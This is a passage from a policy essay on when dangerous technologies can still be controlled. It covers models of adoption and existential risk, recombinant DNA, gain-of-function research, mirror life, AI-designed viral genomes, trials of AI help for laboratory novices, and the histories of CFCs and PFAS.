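When adoption can't be reversed, discovering a harm protects only the people who haven't yet adopted the technology. Early use makes the discovery more likely but leaves fewer people to protect. If only learning mattered, the best share of people to adopt early would be half. The immediate benefit of using the technology raises that share to 0.69. A planner who is slightly too pessimistic to adopt without learning should still allow some early use, up to a believed probability of harm of about 0.29 in this example. The draft's formula puts this limit at 0.33 because it omits the comparison with not adopting at all.

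The model is no reason to worry less about catastrophes. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 4, full early adoption would make sense only if the chance of harm were below about 0.19 per cent, even if people could abandon the technology. If the harm killed everyone in the first period, nobody would be left to use the discovery.

### Which hazards fit which model

Gans thinks learning in the lab suits drugs, building materials and other physical products, which behave in tests much as they do in use. For example, toxicologists can study a new solvent that might cause cancer while nobody uses it, so a delay helps us learn about the risk, but only if someone pays for the study.

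Learning by doing suits technologies whose effects depend on how people respond, such as smartphones in cars. It also works for harms so rare that they would show up only with millions of users, as long as each case harms one person, not the whole world.

Leaded petrol falls in between. Needleman could measure the damage only because children had already breathed the lead. But he needed to study only a few thousand children, and a whole country had been exposed. Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use, which is too favourable to wide adoption for harms like this. A careful trial in one city might have revealed nearly as much as use everywhere, with far fewer people harmed.

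A published design for a lethal virus fits neither model. Nobody chooses what share of the world adopts it, and one user may be enough to cause harm. The first clear sign of that harm could be an epidemic, so only studying the design before publication would help.

Faster adoption can bring evidence sooner if the evidence comes from use, but if it comes from slow laboratory studies, more people will use the technology before the results are in. In Gans's model, though, the planner can stop and think between the two periods. If a product reaches everyone before the harm has had time to appear, the result is the same as if the planner had chosen full adoption.

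### Why speed might lower the total risk

If the old technology is safe, waiting to adopt a new one costs only money. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner instead start from a world that is already dangerous. They argue that faster technological progress will usually make humanity more likely to survive in the long run.

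Their main argument concerns state risk, which builds up with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. Standing nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year brings some chance of war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then a sum over all the levels of technology that humanity passes through:

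total risk = sum of (yearly risk at each level × years spent at that level)

The chance of survival is e^(−total risk). Faster progress doesn't change the yearly risk at each level, but it reduces the number of years spent there. *AI acceleration* compares this to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slower climber is in danger for longer.

Suppose the world must pass through a 50-year period of dangerous technology, with a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and is safe afterwards. The chance of survival is about 90 per cent. If progress were twice as fast and the annual risk stayed the same, the period would last 25 years and the chance of survival would rise to about 95 per cent. If progress stopped partway through, the danger would never end, and the chance of surviving 500 years would be about 37 per cent.

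Faster innovation brings people to the more dangerous levels sooner, which raises the yearly risk. This can still make speed look reckless to the people living through it, but in this model that impression is misleading, because they would have reached those levels anyway.

The argument holds only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough. Otherwise, catastrophe comes sooner or later at any speed, and faster progress may bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect technology to become that safe. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they will give up more consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk first rises with technology and later falls as spending on safety catches up. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it for pollution.

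In the model, this lowers the yearly risk fast enough for survival only if the value of extra consumption falls steeply as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports this condition. They also assume a planner who always makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, although this planner need not care much about the distant future.

In one numerical example, which starts in 1949, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and peaks around the middle of this century. Humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. That is a large benefit over humanity's whole future, but one badly handled invention could cancel it.

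The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the 2020 version of the model. According to a *Summary* of his argument, the model assumed that consumption drives the risk, whereas the growth of technology plausibly drives the worst dangers. If so, limiting consumption doesn't necessarily make a society safer. In the 2024 version the risk depends directly on the level of technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It does answer that narrow point, but their planner also knows how dangerous each technology is and how much safety a given sacrifice will bring, which is the knowledge that Collingridge thought people lack.

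### Risks that come from taking a step

Transition risk comes from taking a particular step, however long people wait before taking it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls it "step risk" and takes the distinction from a 2014 book by Bostrom. In a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the example of a frontier virology laboratory. An experiment there might release something terrible, and performing it sooner doesn't make it safer.

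If a laboratory plans ten experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all is about 90 per cent, whether they take ten years or one. Only cancelling some of the experiments or making them safer would improve those odds. The economist Charles Jones compared this kind of technological progress to Russian roulette.

Running experiments faster may also make each one more or less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this with an exponent, ζ:

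total transition risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed does not change the total. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total by about 41 per cent, which lowers the chance of getting through the ten experiments from about 90 to 87 per cent. If ζ is below 1, speed lowers the total.

There are good reasons to think ζ is often above 1. When inventions arrive faster than inspectors can assess them, some go ahead without a proper check. When researchers do ten experiments one after another, a near miss in the third can lead them to change or cancel the rest. If they do all ten at once, they can't learn from any of them in time to change the others. The comparison with Russian roulette leaves out this kind of learning, because surviving one shot teaches the player nothing that would make the next one safer.

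With good policy, faster development can reduce risk. It gives a careful government more reason to spend on safety, and some safety measures cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that with the best possible policy, speed lowers transition risk under a wider range of conditions, but they call the overall effect ambiguous.

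In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask what speed of progress is safest. They conclude that the rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that there can be an upper limit. If risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, faster growth reduces state risk but increases transition risk, and beyond some speed it adds more risk than it removes.

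### When the argument for speed applies

The argument for speed assumes that everything relevant to the danger speeds up together, including protective technology and the policies that go with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule instead. The yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now and the divisor represents the safety measures. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

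Institutions with a fixed response time are in much the same position, since a speedup can make their controls late. If that happens, moving through dangerous levels of technology faster is not reassuring, because the controls meant to make those levels safe are not yet in place.

Suppose existing dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year for the next 50 years, until better defences end them. Doubling the speed of all technology would halve that period and cut the total risk from about 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. But if the speedup also meant that controls on one new biological technique came too late, and this added three percentage points of risk, total risk would be higher than without the speedup. Nobody knows the real figures, but an estimate of the risk that faster progress removes is no use in a decision without an estimate of the risk it adds.

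The argument for speed is strongest once the window for controlling a technology has closed. After someone publishes a recipe for a dangerous virus, anyone with the skill can use it at any time. The danger lasts until the world has good enough vaccines, detectors and filters, so developing those sooner reduces it. Before publication, the main danger is that the recipe will be published, and working on it faster doesn't help.

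Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also say their result is not a reason to oppose regulating risky technologies, because stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model. *AI acceleration* goes much further, suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But AI that sped up the design of viruses more than vaccines would not produce the balanced progress that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires.

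## Biotechnology

Scientists have publicly debated several kinds of dangerous biological research. Knowledge of the risks and control of the research came in a different order in each case. Mirror life is the best test of Collingridge's argument because biologists described its dangers before anyone could build it. Two older disputes, over recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, provide comparisons.

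### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

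By the end of 1973, other researchers had published a simple way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work restart, with stricter safeguards for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned their advice into guidelines in June 1976.

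The participants at Asilomar only suspected that some of these experiments might do harm, but that was enough to justify a pause that disrupted so little. Few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for most of it, and no industry depended on it. Genentech, the first company to make human insulin in bacteria, was founded only two months before the guidelines came out. The harms that people feared have not appeared, and the institutes began loosening the rules within three years.

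AI would make such a pause harder to arrange. Berg and his colleagues wrote their letter about eight months after the method came out, when only a few laboratories were using it. If an AI system could teach a new method to any competent laboratory in an afternoon, far more people would have to agree to a pause.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability, and most of it is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that might make a dangerous virus spread more easily or kill more often. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced bird flu viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether bird flu could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses to watch for. This type of bird flu had killed more than half of the people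 with confirmed infections.

The public argument began only when the papers were ready for publication. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. Flu researchers agreed to pause their work in January 2012. The board accepted revised versions of the papers in March, and the journals had published both by the end of June.

The researchers resumed their work after a one-year pause. The US government paused its funding for some of this work in October 2014, lifted the pause in December 2017 with a special review in place, and announced a broader policy in May 2024. US policy is now based on a May 2025 executive order that required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules.

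Collingridge's first premise does not hold here, since the hazard was obvious from the projects' stated aim, but control still came late. It would have been easiest to act before a funder approved the experiments. After publication, the government could prevent further experiments, but nobody could withdraw the published results. AI may make review before funding less useful, because if software can suggest changes to a virus, some of the dangerous knowledge could exist before anyone applies for money to test it.

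### Why biologists fear mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror organism, all of these molecules would be reversed. A mirror organism could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all of these molecules would have to reverse at once.

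Some researchers hoped to build a mirror bacterium, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might one day manufacture drugs made of mirror molecules. Such drugs might last a long time because mirror molecules resist the processes that normally break molecules down. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such an organism. Two of them recalled in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards one.

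Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, start from the point that a mirror bacterium would be as hardy as its natural counterpart. It could not use many of the nutrients natural bacteria eat, but several common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist in many natural environments and inside animals.

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step that normally precedes an immune response, and did not reliably trigger antibody production. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria that got in the same way might multiply. Plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, though biologists know less about them.

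Outside the body, the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators and natural antibiotics might not work on them either. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might give some local protection, but nobody could apply them across whole ecosystems. A laboratory could design the bacteria to need an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it.

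The argument combines facts from immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, many of which specialists already knew, and does not depend on a newly discovered mechanism of harm. A few people had raised the danger before, but nobody had worked through it thoroughly, and most of the 38 were sceptical when they began. The knowledge condition could probably have been met years earlier if someone had brought the right specialists together.

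### The objections

The most serious objection is that the case against mirror bacteria is all inference. Researchers have tested the immune response to mirror proteins but not to mirror bacteria, which contain thousands of different molecules and might provoke a response in some other way. The bacteria might also grow too slowly on the food available to them to do much harm. Adamala and colleagues admit that their analysis is uncertain. But building the organism to settle the question could cause the disaster. Studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems would answer part of the question.

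Other critics want to protect useful research. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that fear of them should not stop work on mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues partly agree, and want no new limits on most research with mirror molecules. They do want to prevent work aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, and the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

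It is harder to say whether that line will hold. Chemists can already make some long mirror molecules, and drug companies have good reasons to want more. If companies come to depend on larger and larger mirror molecules, restricting them will become more expensive, and each improvement will also remove an obstacle to building mirror bacteria. Nobody yet depends on the bacteria themselves, but the research that leads to them would become entrenched in the ordinary way.

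Restricting mirror bacteria is unusually easy for now. Nobody sells them, and Adamala and colleagues see little benefit in them because chemists have other ways to make mirror molecules. General Motors expected large profits from leaded petrol in 1921, but no company has a comparable reason to fight a ban on mirror bacteria.

### What has happened since the warning

In February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar conference, participants at an anniversary meeting there endorsed an appeal not to create mirror life. Private foundations helped pay for conferences later that year at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the US National Academies also took up the subject.

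Neither UNESCO's committee, which can only advise, nor a conference can impose rules on laboratories. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists who were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Nearly two years after the warning, much of the response still consisted of explaining the issue. In November 2026, Glickstein (2026) and four colleagues at the research institute RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which set out the basic facts for officials who might be new to the idea.

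### How much time is left

In 2024, Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Glickstein gives ten to thirty years in the RAND guide. The two estimates are not independent, because Matthew Nicotra, an author of the guide, also signed the 2024 warning. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of ten to fifty years and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another of the warning's 38 signatories. He thought it was probably some way off, but said "who knows?" if only a few of the steps turned out to be hard.

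Nobody has measured how much AI shortens this, so the table applies assumed speedups to the remaining research in the RAND estimate. It gives governments four years to respond, the illustrative figure in the model of the usable window. The second row uses a speedup of about 1.2, which scientists' own reports of time saved would imply.

| Speed of the remaining research | Years until someone could build a mirror bacterium | Years to spare after a four-year response |
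|---|---|---|
| As in the estimate | 10 to 30 | 6 to 26 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 8 to 25 | 4 to 21 |
| Twice as fast | 5 to 15 | 1 to 11 |
| Ten times as fast | 1 to 3 | −3 to −1 |

Doubling the speed would use up most of the spare time at the short end of the range. A tenfold speedup is much less likely, because laboratory work would have to speed up almost as much as thinking. AI's best-known achievement in this area, designing new genomes, is also of limited help, because a mirror bacterium's genome could copy a natural one. The hard part is making the molecules and producing a living cell from them.

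The table overstates how long control lasts, because it assumes that control ends only when someone can build the organism. The obstacles will disappear one at a time. Adamala and colleagues want anyone trying to build it to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and they ask governments to review the rules as science advances. If AI makes two or three of those steps cheap, a ban that relied on them will be weaker well before the first mirror cell exists.

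### Viral genomes designed with AI

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported the first complete genomes designed with generative AI. The full study, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* the following August. The researchers used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. They designed genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and based them on the genome of a natural bacteriophage with 11 genes.

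The models produced thousands of candidates. The Decoder (2025) reported that the team picked 302 of them to make. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers assembled 285, and 16 of those gave working viruses. Some of the 16 outcompeted the natural virus. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which a similar mixture of natural viruses could not do.

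A success rate of one in eighteen is high, given that a single wrong letter of DNA can ruin a genome. But the team started from one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, which cannot infect people. According to CAS, a chemistry information service, as genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. The reason, according to *From prompts to genomes*, is that a generated sequence can look fluent and still fail, because all the parts of a genome have to work together. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* states that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

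The new viruses make one kind of early warning less reliable. Biologists often judge an unfamiliar sequence by how closely it resembles known ones. *From prompts to genomes* notes that this evidence gets weaker as designs move away from anything in nature, so these designs need more testing. Parson's argument that new technologies mostly do familiar kinds of harm still applies, because viruses cause disease by infecting cells. But it may become harder to tell from a sequence alone which viruses will cause disease.

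Control over these models depends mainly on how their developers release them. Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, then published Evo 2 openly, so nobody can now recall it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have backed a plan to restrict the small share of biological data that would add most to the risk of misuse and leave the rest open. The plan would work best for unpublished data.

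In a commentary accompanying the study in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University concluded that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not," as quoted by Common Dreams. They want the law to require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which many now do voluntarily. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Scientific American that rules already cover laboratories, genetic modification and dangerous pathogens, and that the challenge is to connect them to computer-based design. Having these rules should make the response faster than it would be in a field with no rules.

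### Automated laboratories

A biological design has no effect until someone makes it, and the need for people and equipment is a large part of what keeps biology under control. Companies are now trying to automate some of this work. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) describes a visit to a laboratory at the American company Ginkgo Bioworks where robots have replaced the benches. The robots are meant to relieve researchers of their most laborious tasks.

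A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, fixed some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals. The person making a request may need little skill, but only because skilled people have set everything up beforehand.

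AI agents are also still poor at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, then compared their choices with the laboratory's. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints helped a lot, which suggests that the agents had the knowledge but did not use it. The scoring is a little harsh, since an agent loses marks for a sensible plan that differs from the laboratory's.

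Automation could weaken control because it reduces the number of people who have to learn a dangerous skill. It could also strengthen control if a few companies own most automated laboratories, because those companies can check requests and refuse some of them, much as the owner of an AI model can when the model runs only on the owner's servers. Turner warns that preventing accidents in such a laboratory is a different job from preventing misuse, and that both are necessary.

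### Whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work

Many biologists think the need for practical skill protects the world from amateurs with bad intentions. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether the model's answers would help a beginner with a real experiment.

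Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks, from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

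| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

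The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out important obstacles, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. The models ran without their usual safety filters. However, a real beginner could study at night, which the trial's rules forbade.

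A later analysis weakens the idea that a lack of practical skills explains the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a choice that needed only a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the practical work with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Bad advice from the models had therefore ruled out success for many people before their practical skills mattered.

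Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Other work also suggests that advice is improving faster than practical results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners without it. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so some beginners were not getting the best results the models could produce.

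A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would probably find a larger effect, though nobody can say how large. Such trials are also slow, so regulators who wait for proof from them will be relying on evidence about outdated models. The trial ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November, by which time AI companies had replaced the models tested.

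### Detection, vaccines and treatments

AI also helps people respond to biological hazards. Better defences give people longer to control a hazard, because action can still work after a release. AI can help people discover an outbreak sooner by picking out unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, provided someone collects samples. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak fifteen days earlier means facing an eighth as many cases.

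Treatments are improving too. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to design two new antibiotics, which worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA. King and colleagues hope that mixtures of designed viruses will treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. A model's ability to write the genome of a virus is largely what makes it both useful for this purpose and worrying.

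Vaccines show the limits of faster design. In January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and authorization took until December, and by then the official death count had passed 1.5 million. Instant design would have saved only days. Most of the time went on manufacturing and on trials, which someone releasing a virus doesn't need to run. AI can shorten trials and manufacturing only a little unless governments prepare factories and plan trials in advance.

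Defences help least against mirror bacteria. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports on a possible way to detect mirror life. Early detection would be valuable if a leak were still inside one building, but after the bacteria had spread through soil and wild animals, a detector could only confirm their presence.

### Which hazards still have a usable window

Governments have more time to act on mirror life than on any other catastrophic biological hazard discussed here. Scientists know enough to justify a ban, little would be lost by imposing one, and there are probably at least several years left to agree on it. Governments could still take too long: if negotiating a treaty took thirteen years, as the American cuts to lead in petrol did, it would exceed the shorter estimates of the time left, even if AI did not speed up the research.

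An experiment on enhanced viruses can be controlled from the time it is proposed until its results come out. Asilomar and the bird flu dispute both suggest that scientists will accept a pause, but only the Asilomar pause came early enough. Governments can still intervene during this period in research they fund. They have less opportunity to do so with private companies, and will have even less if more of the work moves from the laboratory to the computer.

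The genetic sequences of some dangerous viruses are already public, so their designs can no longer be kept secret. Control now depends on materials, equipment and skill. The 2025 trial suggests that lack of skill was still a real barrier for beginners then, and that they had less skill than people had thought. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. This figure is a rough guess, since the forecasters had also greatly overestimated how many participants would finish the 2025 trial. It is still a reason to strengthen controls on materials and build up vaccines and detection now, because these measures don't depend on beginners remaining unskilled.

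Nobody can take back Evo 2, an AI model that designs genomes, now that it has been published. Until they publish a more capable successor, its developers can still test it, decide what data to leave out and keep it on their own servers.

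## New chemicals and materials

New chemicals and materials are the field closest to Collingridge's own examples, because a dangerous chemical usually harms large numbers of people only after factories have made thousands of tonnes of it and people have used it for years. By then the harm can be hard to trace to its source. A dangerous virus, by contrast, could spread around the world from a single laboratory.

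### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded petrol, developed them as refrigerants with his colleagues in 1928, and they went on sale in the early 1930s under the name Freon. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley showed this to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by filling his lungs with one and blowing out a candle. Manufacturers later put CFCs into spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids.

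In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happened to CFCs after they escaped into the air. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they slowly drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules, because a second reaction frees it after each one. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. At the time, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

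The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985, British scientists reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. Molina and Rowland had predicted a slow thinning, but nobody had foreseen this "ozone hole". In September 1987, two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. They signed before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in developing ones. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

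Control worked partly because theory predicted the harm more than a decade before anyone reported the ozone hole. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the harm depended mainly on physical and chemical processes and hardly at all on how people behaved. A scientist who knew how many tonnes of gas had escaped could estimate the damage without knowing whether it came from refrigerators or cans of hairspray.

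Controlling CFCs was also easier than their wide use suggests. Millions of people owned products containing CFCs, but few companies made the chemicals, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Spray cans could use other propellants. The big producers resisted regulation for years, but they could expect to sell the substitutes. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its members soon agreed to help poorer countries pay for the change. Members could also tighten the limits as evidence came in, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

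Anyone with a chemical plant can still make CFCs, but large-scale production is detectable in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

This success depended on timing. CFCs were about 44 years old when Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974. If sales had grown twice as fast, the world would have reached its 1974 level of use in about 1952, roughly five years before James Lovelock invented the detector that first found CFCs in ordinary air. The ozone hole might have opened before anyone could explain it.

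### PFAS

Several of the first substitutes for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Some of the refrigerants now replacing them belong to another troublesome group, the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS). In these chemicals, fluorine atoms take the place of hydrogen along a chain of carbon atoms. The bond between carbon and fluorine is one of the strongest in chemistry, so PFAS resist heat, water and grease, and hardly break down in nature. Companies have used them since about 1950 in non-stick pans, stain-proof fabrics and firefighting foam. The two PFAS that companies used most at first were PFOA and PFOS. The human body takes about three years to get rid of half its PFOA and about five years for half its PFOS.

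Evidence of harm grew along with use, but for decades most of it stayed inside the companies. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) gives a timeline. DuPont did its first toxicity study on rats in 1961. In 1978, the manufacturer 3M gave PFOA to monkeys for 90 days. All the monkeys on the highest dose died, as did three of the four on the next highest. In 1981, after a rat study found abnormal eyes in fetuses, DuPont moved female workers away from PFOA. Two of eight babies born to exposed workers had malformed eyes or tear ducts. A second rat study was less worrying, and the company let women return the following year. In 1993, 3M had preliminary evidence that PFOS passed into the milk of goats, and apparently did not publish it.

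*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) analysed 39 internal documents that a lawyer had obtained by suing DuPont. They show that PFAS manufacturers knew by 1970 that the chemicals were "highly toxic when inhaled", and had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before the public learned of such findings. The collection is small and came from lawsuits, so it may not represent everything the companies did.

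Robert Kehoe defended leaded petrol by dominating the published research. PFAS makers relied more on secrecy, and Gaber and colleagues found no evidence in the industry documents they studied that the companies had paid for favourable studies. AI would have helped little against this secrecy. When Gaber and colleagues searched a medical database for research on PFAS toxicity, they found only 66 papers from before 1980. An AI system that had read them all would still have missed the companies' unpublished rat and monkey studies.

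Public research grew quickly after about 2000, and regulators have kept lowering their limits since. In 2009 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 400 parts per trillion of PFOA. It lowered the figure to 70 for PFOA and PFOS combined in 2016, and to 0.004 for PFOA alone in 2022, though it then proposed a legal limit of 4. For the 2022 figure, the EPA drew on research into children's immune systems. In Grandjean's study of 587 seven-year-olds, children with twice as much PFOA and PFOS in their blood had, overall, at most half the antibodies from their vaccinations.

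PFAS are much harder to control than CFCs because there are so many of them. The EU auditors' report *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (Europäischer Rechnungshof, 2026) puts the number at about 10,000, of which industry makes and uses more than 1,400. Many remain unregulated, and a third of member states do no checks to enforce the PFAS restrictions in EU chemicals law. When a government bans one PFAS, a manufacturer can often switch to a close relative. AI would make this easier, because a model can quickly propose many variants of a banned molecule.

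Rules for whole groups of chemicals solve that problem, but they take time. *Universal PFAS Restriction*, by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, reports that five national authorities were already gathering evidence for an EU-wide restriction in 2020. The formal process began in July 2021, and the last scientific committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the law is planned for early 2027. Meanwhile, the EU has added one subgroup, the long-chain PFCAs, to its list of persistent pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026).

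| | CFCs | PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use from | early 1930s | about 1950 |
| Public evidence of serious harm | 1974 | late 1990s |
| Control of the whole group | 1987 treaty | EU law planned for 2027 |
| After emissions stop | Ozone re-forms over decades | The chemicals remain in soil and water |

PFAS fit Collingridge's second premise well, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used. They fit his first premise, that a technology's harms can't be known early on, only if "known" means known to the public, because the manufacturers had grounds for concern while the business was still young.

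### Predicting new crystals

AI has greatly sped up the computational search for new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. A crystal counts as stable in these calculations if rearranging its atoms into other known crystals would not lower their energy. The calculations usually assume a temperature of absolute zero and do not show how to make the crystal. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) cites DeepMind's own observation that making a single new crystal can take months of painstaking experiments.

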